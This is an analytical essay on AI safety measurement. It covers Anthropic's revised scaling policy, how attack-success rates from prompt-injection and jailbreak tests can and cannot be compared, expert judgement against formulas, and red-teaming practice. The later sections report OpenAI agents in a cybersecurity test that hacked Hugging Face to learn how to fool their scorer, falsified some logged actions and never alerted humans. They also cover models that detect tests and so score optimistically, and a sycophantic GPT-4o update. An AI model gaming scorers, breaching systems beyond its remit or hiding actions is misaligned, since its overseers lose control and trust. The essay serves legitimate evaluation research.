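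The rewrite combined two changes. The first, replacing fixed tests with arguments, had largely happened in 2024. The second, new in 2026, was that Anthropic stopped promising to keep its own risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates the measures it will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry. It reasons that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. A critic could agree with replacing tests with arguments and still think the second change a serious loss.

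Anthropic replies that fixed thresholds never removed discretion, because when its models approached the old thresholds, nobody could say for certain whether they had crossed them. The dispute over a factor of two supports this, since that threshold was fully numerical and the company still had to use its judgement. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, takes a middle position in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow, but it points out that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to say about itself. It also fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

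Still, unlike an argument, a limit written down beforehand would at least make a company explain any change to it. That would help if, as Mowshowitz worries, each new model is only a modest step beyond the last, so no single release ever looks like the moment to stop. NASA accepted damage to the space shuttle's O-rings in the same way, flight by flight.

Anthropic's main check on its own discretion is outside review, which it describes as an experiment. Reviewers may publish their disagreements, and Anthropic gives unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. The policy requires outside review in only two cases. The first is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, though that review may be private. The second is when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has determined crosses the threshold for automated research. When Anthropic introduced version 3 of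 the policy, it said that its models did not yet require outside review but that it was already running pilots. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the report alone, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic removed nothing.

METR had far more access when it investigated research speed, but much less of the evidence became public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published its conclusions in full, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

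## When safety scores can be compared, and when they cannot

More disclosure helps outsiders only if they can tell which published figures can be compared. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark in July. In September, the figure for the same model, benchmark and number of attempts was 4.8%. Nothing suggests that Opus 5 had changed, but Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reported, and Gray Swan now ran the test with safeguards that sometimes send a request to an older model.

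The September test covered both models, and the newer one, Claude Fable 5.1, had a rate almost four fifths lower than Opus 5's. Comparing Opus 5's 2.0% from July with Claude Fable 5.1's 1.0% from September would suggest that the risk had only halved.

### What an attack success rate estimates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft Research examine when safety scores can be meaningfully compared. In medicine, they point out, a study couldn't show that a new drug is better than an old one by comparing two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the two survival rates are different quantities. The researchers argue that research on attacking AI models often makes this kind of comparison.

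In their account an attack success rate is an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll, and a threat model defines what it estimates. The threat model has three parts: the criteria for success (which responses count as undesirable), a distribution of goals (what attackers want from the model, and how often they want each thing), and the conditions, such as what attackers know and how many attempts they get. The quantity is then

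$$\alpha=\Pr_{P\sim\mathcal D}\left[s(R,P)=1\right]$$

where *P* is a harmful request drawn from the distribution of goals $\mathcal D$, *R* is the model's response under the stated conditions, and *s* equals 1 if the response meets the criteria.

Nobody can observe this quantity directly, so a test uses a list of prompts in place of the distribution of goals, and a judge (a person or a program) in place of the criteria.

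Two rates can be meaningfully compared if the quantities behind them are worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and if each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Precision alone is not enough, because a developer could count exactly how often a model uses the word "hibiscus", to take their example, and learn nothing about safety.

Using the same test procedure twice doesn't guarantee that the scores can be compared. If a company trains its new model on the test's questions, the old and new scores no longer measure the same thing. Procedures also don't always have to be identical for scores to be comparable. A fair test of toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but the scores can be compared as long as both versions use the same definition of toxic speech.

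These conditions don't apply to a red team that only wants to show that a failure can happen. One transcript is enough for that, and Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exclude such work from their criticism.

### One attempt or many

Their main example of incoherence is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported that the team's new attack method succeeded on 89% of goals against a Llama 2 model, while an established method, GCG, succeeded on 31%. Huang's team collected 392 responses to each prompt for the new method, eight at each of 49 output settings, and used a scoring program to pick the one most likely to count as a success. They collected one response per prompt for GCG.

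Suppose an attempt has only a 1% chance of success, and attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{392}\approx 98\%$$

The new method may still be better than GCG, but the gap between 89% and 31% can't show it.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of the output settings, which control how randomly a model chooses its words. They gave 100 prompts from the original study to two Llama 2 models and collected 49 responses to each prompt at each of the 49 settings. The share of individual responses that succeeded stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success among their 49 responses rose as the settings became more random.

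This happened because more randomness changed how the chances of success were spread across prompts. Many prompts became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but others went from practically no chance to a small one. The average chance barely changed, but the small chances added up over 49 attempts. Huang and colleagues had concluded that some settings made models more vulnerable, which was mostly untrue for a single response.

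Repeated attempts may also explain some of the apparent power of more elaborate attacks. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing about 50 attempts for each goal, with a baseline of a single response to the unaltered prompt. On one Llama 2 model, the baseline succeeded 31% of the time and the best jailbreak 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the same unaltered prompts 50 attempts each at a very random setting, the success rate was 83%. They used a different judge, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but many of the other jailbreaks in the original study had scored below 60%.

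Two models with the same single-attempt failure rate can behave very differently. In a hypothetical case, models X and Y both fail on 10% of single attempts. Model X has a 10% chance of failing on any prompt, independently on each attempt, while model Y always fails on a tenth of the prompts and never fails on the rest.

| Attempts per prompt | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
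| 50 | 99.5% | 10% |

Against a persistent attacker, Y is much safer. It is also probably easier to fix, since its developer can find the prompts it fails on. But anyone who enters one of those prompts will get a harmful answer every time.

Real models fall somewhere between X and Y. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 card that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen, and that the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of the 200 would almost always succeed, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others. Anthropic's computer-use test in September had 14 scenarios, and 11 out of 14 is 78.6%. The attacks therefore probably succeeded in 11 scenarios and failed in three, and a rate based on so few scenarios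 is less precise than its decimal place implies.

Converting a single-attempt attack success rate into a rate for many attempts requires knowing how the chance of success varies across test cases, so a developer has to measure both rates. When VentureBeat compared four developers' documents in mid-2026, only Anthropic reported results at several attempt budgets, and each developer that published a prompt-injection test used a different one.

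Safety scores can sometimes be compared even when attackers had more attempts against one model than the other. On the Gray Swan benchmark in July, attackers given one attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, while those given fifteen attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time. Opus 5 had the lower rate even though attackers had more chances to break it, so it was more robust to those attacks.

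### How much a clean result proves

A score of zero failures has its own problem. Suppose a model passes 300 independent trials without a failure. The highest true failure rate that would still produce such a clean run 5% of the time is the *p* that solves

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05$$

which is about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the bound is three divided by the number of trials.

Fable 5.1 gave no harmful responses to 300 election-related requests on Anthropic's consumer site. Without the site's system prompt, it gave one, for a score of 99.67%. Neither result rules out a true harmful-response rate of 1%, and the difference between them doesn't show that the system prompt had any effect.

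The Decoder reported in July that no attack on Opus 5's browser agent had succeeded across 129 test scenarios, and suggested that Anthropic might have solved the problem for browsers. With no successes in 129 trials, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%. At that rate, attacks on a million browsing sessions could succeed up to 23,000 times. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 trials with no successful attacks.

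The bound accounts only for chance variation in the test results. It holds only if future attacks resemble those in the test, but real attackers look for something the developer didn't try. Anthropic writes that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". Repeating each scenario adds little information, because attempts within one scenario tend to succeed or fail together.

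### Faulty judges and faulty prompts

Human reading is slow, so a program usually decides whether an attack worked. If the judge catches a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless responses, the rate it will report on average is

$$t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses. The expected failure rate based on the judge's verdicts is 46% for the first model and 60% for the second, because the judge makes different mistakes about each. Their figures imply that it catches 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe responses, while for the second model it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of safe responses.

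In published results, changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of those it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models rarely flagged harmless responses but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. On this set, the classifier would overcount successful jailbreaks by about 17%, and the weakest chat model would report less than a tenth of the true number.

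A judge's false positives accumulate when attackers get many attempts at each goal. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers as harmful. If those errors are independent, after 392 attempts per goal the judge will have wrongly declared about 98% of the goals met.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from four open models under five kinds of attack, and found that the judges matched the labels little better than chance. In one case, an attack that relied on large numbers of attempts had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

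The "coin flip" in the title overstates how bad automated judges are in general, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. That leaves out plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The study is better evidence about the difficult cases, which also determine the ranking when most attacks fail.

A safety score can also mislead because some test prompts ask for acceptable content. Chu and colleagues reported that attacks in their "political activities" category succeeded more than 80% of the time on two OpenAI models, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the category's ten prompts with the policy and judged that answering one would clearly violate it, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Another category included a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. A model that helpfully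 answers such questions gets a worse safety score.

### Tests that models max out or recognise

Safety tests can become saturated too, as Anthropic's tests of automated research did. One reason OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) gave for building its automated red-teaming system was that the company's latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests.

Saturation can make alarming scores hard to interpret, as well as reassuring ones. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training could run a deceptive political campaign on simulated social media. The model scored 29.5 out of 32 in one scenario and 28.5 in the other, within the range that Anthropic associates with its upper threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive", partly because the scores were near the maximum and partly because other Claude models had played the targets.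 Persuading simulated voters is weak evidence that a model could persuade real ones. Still, Anthropic had chosen the test itself, and judged it inadequate when the score became worrying.

A model may also detect that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models to tell test prompts from prompts typical of real use. Given a random prompt of each kind, the best classifier for every model would identify the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the models represent the difference internally, but this alone doesn't show that it affects their behaviour.

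If models behave differently when they recognize a test, their safety scores could be too high or too low. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that benchmark scores become "optimistic upper bounds" because a model may behave better when it knows it is being watched. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may also behave worse if it works out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A tester who sees a model delete a simulated company's files might therefore overestimate the danger.

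Safety scores are harder to compare across models because newer models seem to be more aware that they are being tested. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states to estimate how often this awareness shaped the model's choices. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that it shaped a choice in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

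In a hypothetical example, if both models never misbehaved in those transcripts and misbehaved in 10% of the others, Opus 5 would misbehave in 6.8% of the audit and Mythos 5.2 in 5.7%. Mythos 5.2, the newer model, would look safer without being any safer in use. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the real effect is larger, smaller or in the other direction. cheema complains that the company reports how common awareness is but offers little or no estimate of how it changes behaviour. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists among its limitations the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes.

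### One system card, opposite rankings

The September card for Fable 5.1 shows how much can depend on the choice of measure. Anthropic reports prompt-injection results for several settings, attackers and attempt budgets. The table compares Fable 5.1 with Opus 5. Both models had extended thinking on and ran without the extra safeguards meant to catch injected instructions. Lower figures are better.

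| Test and measure | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 1 attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Coding, earlier attacker, successful attempts | 9.26% | 2.68% |
| Coding, earlier attacker, scenarios breached in 200 attempts | 31 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, successful attempts | 56.87% | 90.93% |
| Coding, stronger attacker, scenarios breached in 200 attempts | 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
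| Computer use, successful attempts | 0.07% | 0.18% |
| Computer use, scenarios breached in 200 attempts | 2 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

Two tests of coding safety use the same 40 scenarios but different automated attackers. Opus 5 looks safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker, but less safe against the stronger one.

The main explanation is that the coding tests barely tested Fable 5.1. When a classifier flags a request as hacking, Anthropic's system passes it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses credited to Fable 5.1, compared with 57% of those credited to Opus 5. Fable 5.1 itself answered only 369 requests, and no attack on those succeeded. Against the stronger attacker, it answered 2,826 requests and again no attack succeeded, whereas attacks on Opus 5 itself did.

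The 9.26% figure is therefore valid for a customer who wants to know how the product behaves, because the product includes the older model. It is weak evidence of whether Fable 5.1 resists attacks better than Opus 5. The perfect record on direct requests may also overstate how safe the new model is, since the classifier had already removed the requests it rated most suspicious.

For computer use, the models' ranking depends on whether we count successful attempts or the scenarios in which they occurred. Attackers made 2,800 attempts against each model and succeeded twice against Fable 5.1 and five times against Opus 5. If the models were equally robust, seven independent successes would split 5 to 2 or more unevenly about 45% of the time, so Anthropic rightly treats the difference as noise. All five successes against Opus 5 also came from one scenario, which makes them closer to one piece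 of evidence than to five.

The 1.0% in the second row is an average across settings with different success rates. After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 4.1% of cases when Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other tools. A company that wants an agent to operate its staff's computers should plan for the 4.1% rate, as should anyone who expects attackers to choose the weakest setting.

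The labels on test conditions can also be wrong. Gray Swan discovered that runs marked "without thinking" in earlier cards had let the newer Claude models think, because a default setting had changed. Neither company had known this, so readers were comparing models under mislabeled conditions until Anthropic corrected the error in the September card.

### What a fixed test can catch

None of this makes comparison hopeless. It is on firmest ground when a developer runs two versions of its own model on the same prompts, with the same judge, safeguards and number of attempts. Even a mediocre judge may then be good enough. If its error rates *t* and *f* are the same for both versions, the expected difference in their single-attempt scores is

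$$(t-f)(\alpha_{\text{new}}-\alpha_{\text{old}})$$

If a judge has the same error rates on two models and flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones, its errors shrink the average measured difference between the models' failure rates but don't reverse it. For example, if the judge catches 76% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, a true rise of five percentage points appears on average as a rise of three. Equal error rates are more plausible for two versions from one company, which tend to write alike, than for models from different companies, but they still need checking whenever a new version's style changes.

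Such tests find differences that people would miss. Without a system prompt, for example, Fable 5.1 scored 1.67 points lower than Opus 5 on harmful requests, which no tester would notice by chatting with the two models for a week. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual standard of evidence, a company would need about 2,400 separate requests for each model.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on the same 112 harmful computer tasks it had used for the Opus 5 card. Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of them and Opus 5 refused 93.75%, so Mythos 5.1 failed 16 tasks and Opus 5 failed seven. Using the same tasks makes the comparison statistically more powerful, because only tasks where the two models' results differ affect the test. If Mythos 5.1 failed the seven tasks that Opus 5 failed and nine others, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time.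 If the two models failed entirely different tasks, the figure would be about 9%. Anthropic could show how far the failures overlap by publishing the result for each task.

Even this comparison is flawed, because the rate for Opus 5 averages runs with and without extended thinking, while Mythos 5.1 always used it. Mythos 5, the direct predecessor of Mythos 5.1, also scored 85.71%, so whether the result is a regression depends on which older model a customer is replacing.

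Developers have to replace a test once models score near its maximum or staff start training models towards it. To keep scores comparable, they can run the old model again whenever the test changes, as Anthropic did when it ran Opus 5 on the September version of the benchmark. This takes computing time, and it becomes impossible once a company has retired the old model or lost access to a competitor's.

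## How far expert judgement can be trusted

A fixed test measures only what its designers thought to include, so a company has to rely on people's judgement for anything else. But since the 1920s, researchers have compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, and the formulas have usually been at least as accurate. This is the strongest argument for letting safety scores outweigh a tester's worries.

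### Experts against formulas

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of combining evidence. In the clinical method, people think about the evidence informally and perhaps discuss it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, they apply a fixed procedure, such as an equation, that always gives the same answer for the same data.

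In an early comparison in 1928, the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 offenders released on parole in Illinois. He listed 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and simply counted how many were favourable in each case. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

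In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those made mechanically, such as by a formula. The mechanical method did at least as well as the experts in all of them, although the experts often had more information. In one study, counsellors predicted students' college grades from test results, school records, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview. A formula that used only an aptitude score and the high school record was about as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

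*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the largest review, combined 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than experts' predictions. They were clearly better in 63 studies, about equal in 65 and clearly worse in eight. In an earlier report on this research, Grove and Meehl defined "clearly better" as an advantage of roughly the difference between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. They found that experts' training and experience made little or no difference, and that the eight studies favouring experts had nothing obvious in common.

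Dawes (1979) argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that a formula can beat expert intuition even if nobody has worked out the best weight for each factor, and that equal weights do well. One of his examples, retold by Harford (2026) in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, scored couples by how often they had sex minus how often they argued. In a small study, the score was negative for all 12 unhappy couples and positive for 28 of 30 happy couples.

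Bishop and Trout conclude from this research that experts who make high-stakes judgements would often do better to ignore most of the evidence and use "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve".

### Noise

Much of a formula's advantage over experts comes from its consistency. Two experts can disagree about the same case, and one expert can judge it differently on different days. This unwanted variation in judgement is called noise.

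In a 1970 study by Goldberg, 29 clinicians judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg estimated how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, and built a formula from those weights to imitate the clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula used only information that its clinician also had, so its advantage must have come from applying the same weights every time.

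Experts on AI risk disagree, as Anthropic's three chemistry experts did about Mythos 5.1. If the company had consulted only one of them, its evidence would have depended on which one it chose. Averaging four independent judgements halves the noise of a single judgement, but it doesn't remove mistakes that all the experts share.

Differences between testers aren't always noise, however. Three of the twelve people who tested version B of the chatbot saw it encourage harmful plans. The other nine didn't, but they may have tried different things, so their experience doesn't contradict what the three saw. Luck still affects what a small team finds. If the company had hired only two of the twelve, chosen at random, there would have been a 55% chance that neither was among those three.

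### A refusal rate is not a formula

These studies compare ways of combining evidence, and provide little information about whether numbers are better evidence than words. Grove and Meehl point out that a formula can include a clinician's rating or a nurse's note that a patient is "withdrawn", because people can turn anything in a written record into a code.

A 1941 study by Wittman used a formula to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The formula combined 30 ratings from patients' histories and psychiatric examinations, some of them highly impressionistic. The reported figures imply that it was right for about 81% of the 343 patients, compared with 45% for the psychiatric staff. Ratings like these supported accurate predictions when a fixed rule combined them.

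The research therefore favours fixed rules more than numbers. A committee that looks at two refusal rates, reads the memo on version B and talks it over is using the clinical method, even if it ends up following the scores. A mechanical rule could also use the memo. For example, the company could commit to delaying a version if it refuses fewer harmful requests than the last one or if two or more testers see it encourage self-harm.

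It would be hard to show that such a rule worked. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) lists what people need to build a good formula. They must be confident that they have included the right variables, have a reliable measure of the outcome and a body of similar past cases, and expect conditions to stay much the same. The formula must also be worth the effort of building it. Burgess had 3,000 cases and knew how each had turned out. An AI company has far fewer past releases and no agreed measure of how much harm each one did, and its models and safeguards may change within months.

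Grove and Meehl fairly reply that experts rarely have a proven record either. They object to clinicians who demand proof that a formula works in their own clinic but have never counted how often their own judgements were right. A lack of past cases weakens the argument for relying on the testers as well as for relying on the rule. But it also means that nobody can cite the 136 studies as evidence that refusal rates predict harm better than testers do.

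Researchers had also defined the outcomes in those studies, such as parole violations, in advance. A new AI model may fail in a way that nobody has listed, and a formula can't give weight to something it doesn't include.

### The broken leg

Meehl discussed a similar problem in 1954. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, and a researcher then learns that the professor has broken a thigh bone and is in a hip cast. The researcher should ignore the formula.

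Grove and Meehl believe that experts make exceptions to formulas far too often. When an expert and a formula agree on a yes-or-no prediction, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in their accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. If experts were usually right in those cases, they would be more accurate than the formula overall. They generally aren't, so they must tend to be wrong when they depart from it.

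Grove and Meehl acknowledge that this argument doesn't prove every kind of override is a mistake. In an invented example, an expert departs from a formula in 20 cases. In five of them, the expert has noticed a real broken leg and is right every time. In the other 15, the expert has only weighed the usual facts inconsistently and is right four times. Overall, the formula is right in 11 cases and the expert in nine. But if the expert stopped acting on broken legs and changed nothing else, the expert would be right in only four. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of departure. If research showed that broken-leg overrides improve accuracy, they would want experts to make them only when the case was clear-cut.

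The professor's injury is a clear case because both the fact and its consequence are almost certain. Anyone can see the cast, and everyone knows that someone wearing one can't walk to the cinema.

Few red-team findings clearly establish both what a model did and what the consequences would be. GPT-6 Astra's attack on a hardened browser came close, because the model ran commands on the underlying machine and the consequences of that ability are well understood. The memo on version B establishes only what the model did, since transcripts can prove what it wrote, but nobody knows how many users would have such conversations or what they would do afterwards. A tester's impression that a model feels slightly off, as with ChatGPT in April 2025, establishes neither by itself.

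### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein concluded that experts' intuitions deserve trust under two conditions. The situation must contain reliable signs of what is happening or will happen next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs. The two had expected to disagree, because Kahneman was known for showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein studied people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders.

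Nurses who care for premature and sick newborns can meet both conditions. In one study, nurses recognised life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs the nurses had used. Some of these weren't yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

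As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed and observed candidates for officer training, and felt sure he could tell how well they would do. Feedback from the training school indicated that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He and Klein therefore warn against treating confidence as a sign of accuracy.

Red-teamers probably meet the conditions for reliable judgement when they assess how to get past a safeguard. The model replies within seconds, so a tester can try thousands of approaches and see which ones work. Red-teamers are much less likely to meet those conditions when they predict how much harm a model will do after release. Feedback on those predictions takes months, if it comes at all, and by then the testers may be working on a different model. If the company fixes a flaw before release, the testers never find out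 whether it would have hurt anyone.

Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for professionals to be skilled at some parts of their work and not others, and they call this fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but poor at spotting signs of fraud. A committee should therefore ask what a tester has had the chance to learn, rather than how experienced or confident the tester is.

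Testers can also create the behaviour they expect. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them. A tester who suspects that a model will encourage self-harm can keep steering a conversation until the model does so. The transcript is still useful, because a real user might be just as persistent, but it should include everything the tester wrote.

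An unexplained feeling can still be a good reason to investigate. Skilled doctors notice when a case doesn't fit any familiar pattern and then search for the right diagnosis. Testers who feel uneasy about a model could search for the cause by having a colleague ask them about particular conversations, as the researchers did with the nurses.

### What red teams find

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what Microsoft's red team learned from testing more than 100 AI products. One lesson is that benchmarks measure known kinds of harm, so they can miss harms that arise from new abilities. To find out how people might misuse a persuasive model, the team connected one to speech software and built a working demonstration of an automated scammer.

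In another exercise, a model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the testers put the instructions in an image. The model would have scored well on a refusal test with only typed requests.

Bullwinkel and colleagues use models to grade answers. They find that this works for simple tasks, such as recognising hate speech, but is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where they have had to ask specialists.

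Some of the team's testers have played distressed users, such as someone who is grieving or intends to harm themselves. These roles are close to the subject of the memo on version B. The team is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines that give examples of acceptable and risky replies and sort the possible harms by severity. Shared guidelines should reduce noise, though Bullwinkel and colleagues give no figures for how often testers agree.

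A red team that gets one harmful answer from a model may not know how likely the same prompt is to work again, why it worked, or how harmful the answer is, since people disagree about what counts as harm. A traditional software flaw is usually easier to reproduce, explain and rate for severity. Repeating the prompt can show how often it works. When one red team tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

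The Microsoft paper is a team's account of its own work, without a comparison group. It doesn't show how many failures the team missed, or how many of its findings turned out not to matter. Feffer and Sinha (2024) are more sceptical. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, they argue that it remains unclear what AI red teaming means, and that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A statement that testers found nothing is of little use unless it also describes who they were, what they tried and how long they had.

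### Reading transcripts for a motive

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research learned in six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board.

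Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These counts show the scale of the incident and do not depend on what the agents wanted.

OpenAI had reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The transcripts pointed mainly to a different motive, which was to find clues about how the automated scorer worked so that the agents could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. They had found another way to produce the required answers, but believed that the scorer would check their method.

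METR examined 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and 89 showed interest in solutions or records of other attempts. Around 60% were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and roughly 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or records. OpenAI's first explanation therefore had some basis but was incomplete.

What OpenAI should fix depends on the agents' motive. Better protection for the solutions would do little to stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer. Removing impossible tasks might do more, although it wouldn't explain why the agents would attack another company to get a good score.

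The agents' reasoning also makes it hard to blame the attack on a misunderstanding of the rules. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none alerted one.

This evidence has its own weaknesses. The transcripts were far too long for the three researchers to read, so they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they took some time to notice. It also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was analysing, which may have made the agents' motives look better than they were. The researchers had no time to check the classification of motives in detail.

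Agents had also falsified some of their recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments. The agents did little to disguise their reasoning, which makes it more credible, but an agent's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour.

### Whether, how often, how badly and why

Neither kind of evidence is better for every question about a failure.

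| Question | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the failure exist? | For a new kind of failure, a transcript that others can reproduce | Finding nothing proves little |
| How often does it happen? | A repeated test on realistic requests | Rare failures need very large samples |
| How severe is it? | Specialists' judgement, using written standards | Specialists disagree |
| Why does it happen? | Transcripts, followed by experiments that change one condition at a time | Stated reasons may not be the real ones |

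The memo on version B answers the first question. The twelve testers have had little chance to learn to predict how often real users would run into the problem. Instead of asking them to guess, the committee would get a better estimate by running a few thousand simulated conversations, based on the ones in the memo, and counting the failures. A specialist in suicide prevention could then judge how dangerous B's replies were.

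## GPT-4o in April 2025: good scores overrode testers' doubts

In April 2025 OpenAI faced a choice much like the one about version B. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, had done well on OpenAI's tests, but some of the company's expert testers had doubts about it. OpenAI released the update, began withdrawing it four days later, and then published a fuller account of the decision than AI companies usually give.

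### What OpenAI knew and decided

The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, OpenAI rates them with several reward signals, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them against their interest.

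For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful with the highest scores on intelligence and safety tests, and tried those on some users. Users preferred the answers of one version, called HH inside the company, and were more likely to come back to it every day.

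| Evidence on the update | Result | Could it reveal sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good | Poorly, since none tracked it |
| Safety evaluations | Among the best candidates | Poorly, since most concerned malicious users |
| A/B test | Users liked it | Poorly, since users may like flattery |
| Expert testers | It "felt" slightly off | Yes, if someone followed it up |

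OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It decided to launch, citing positive signals from users.

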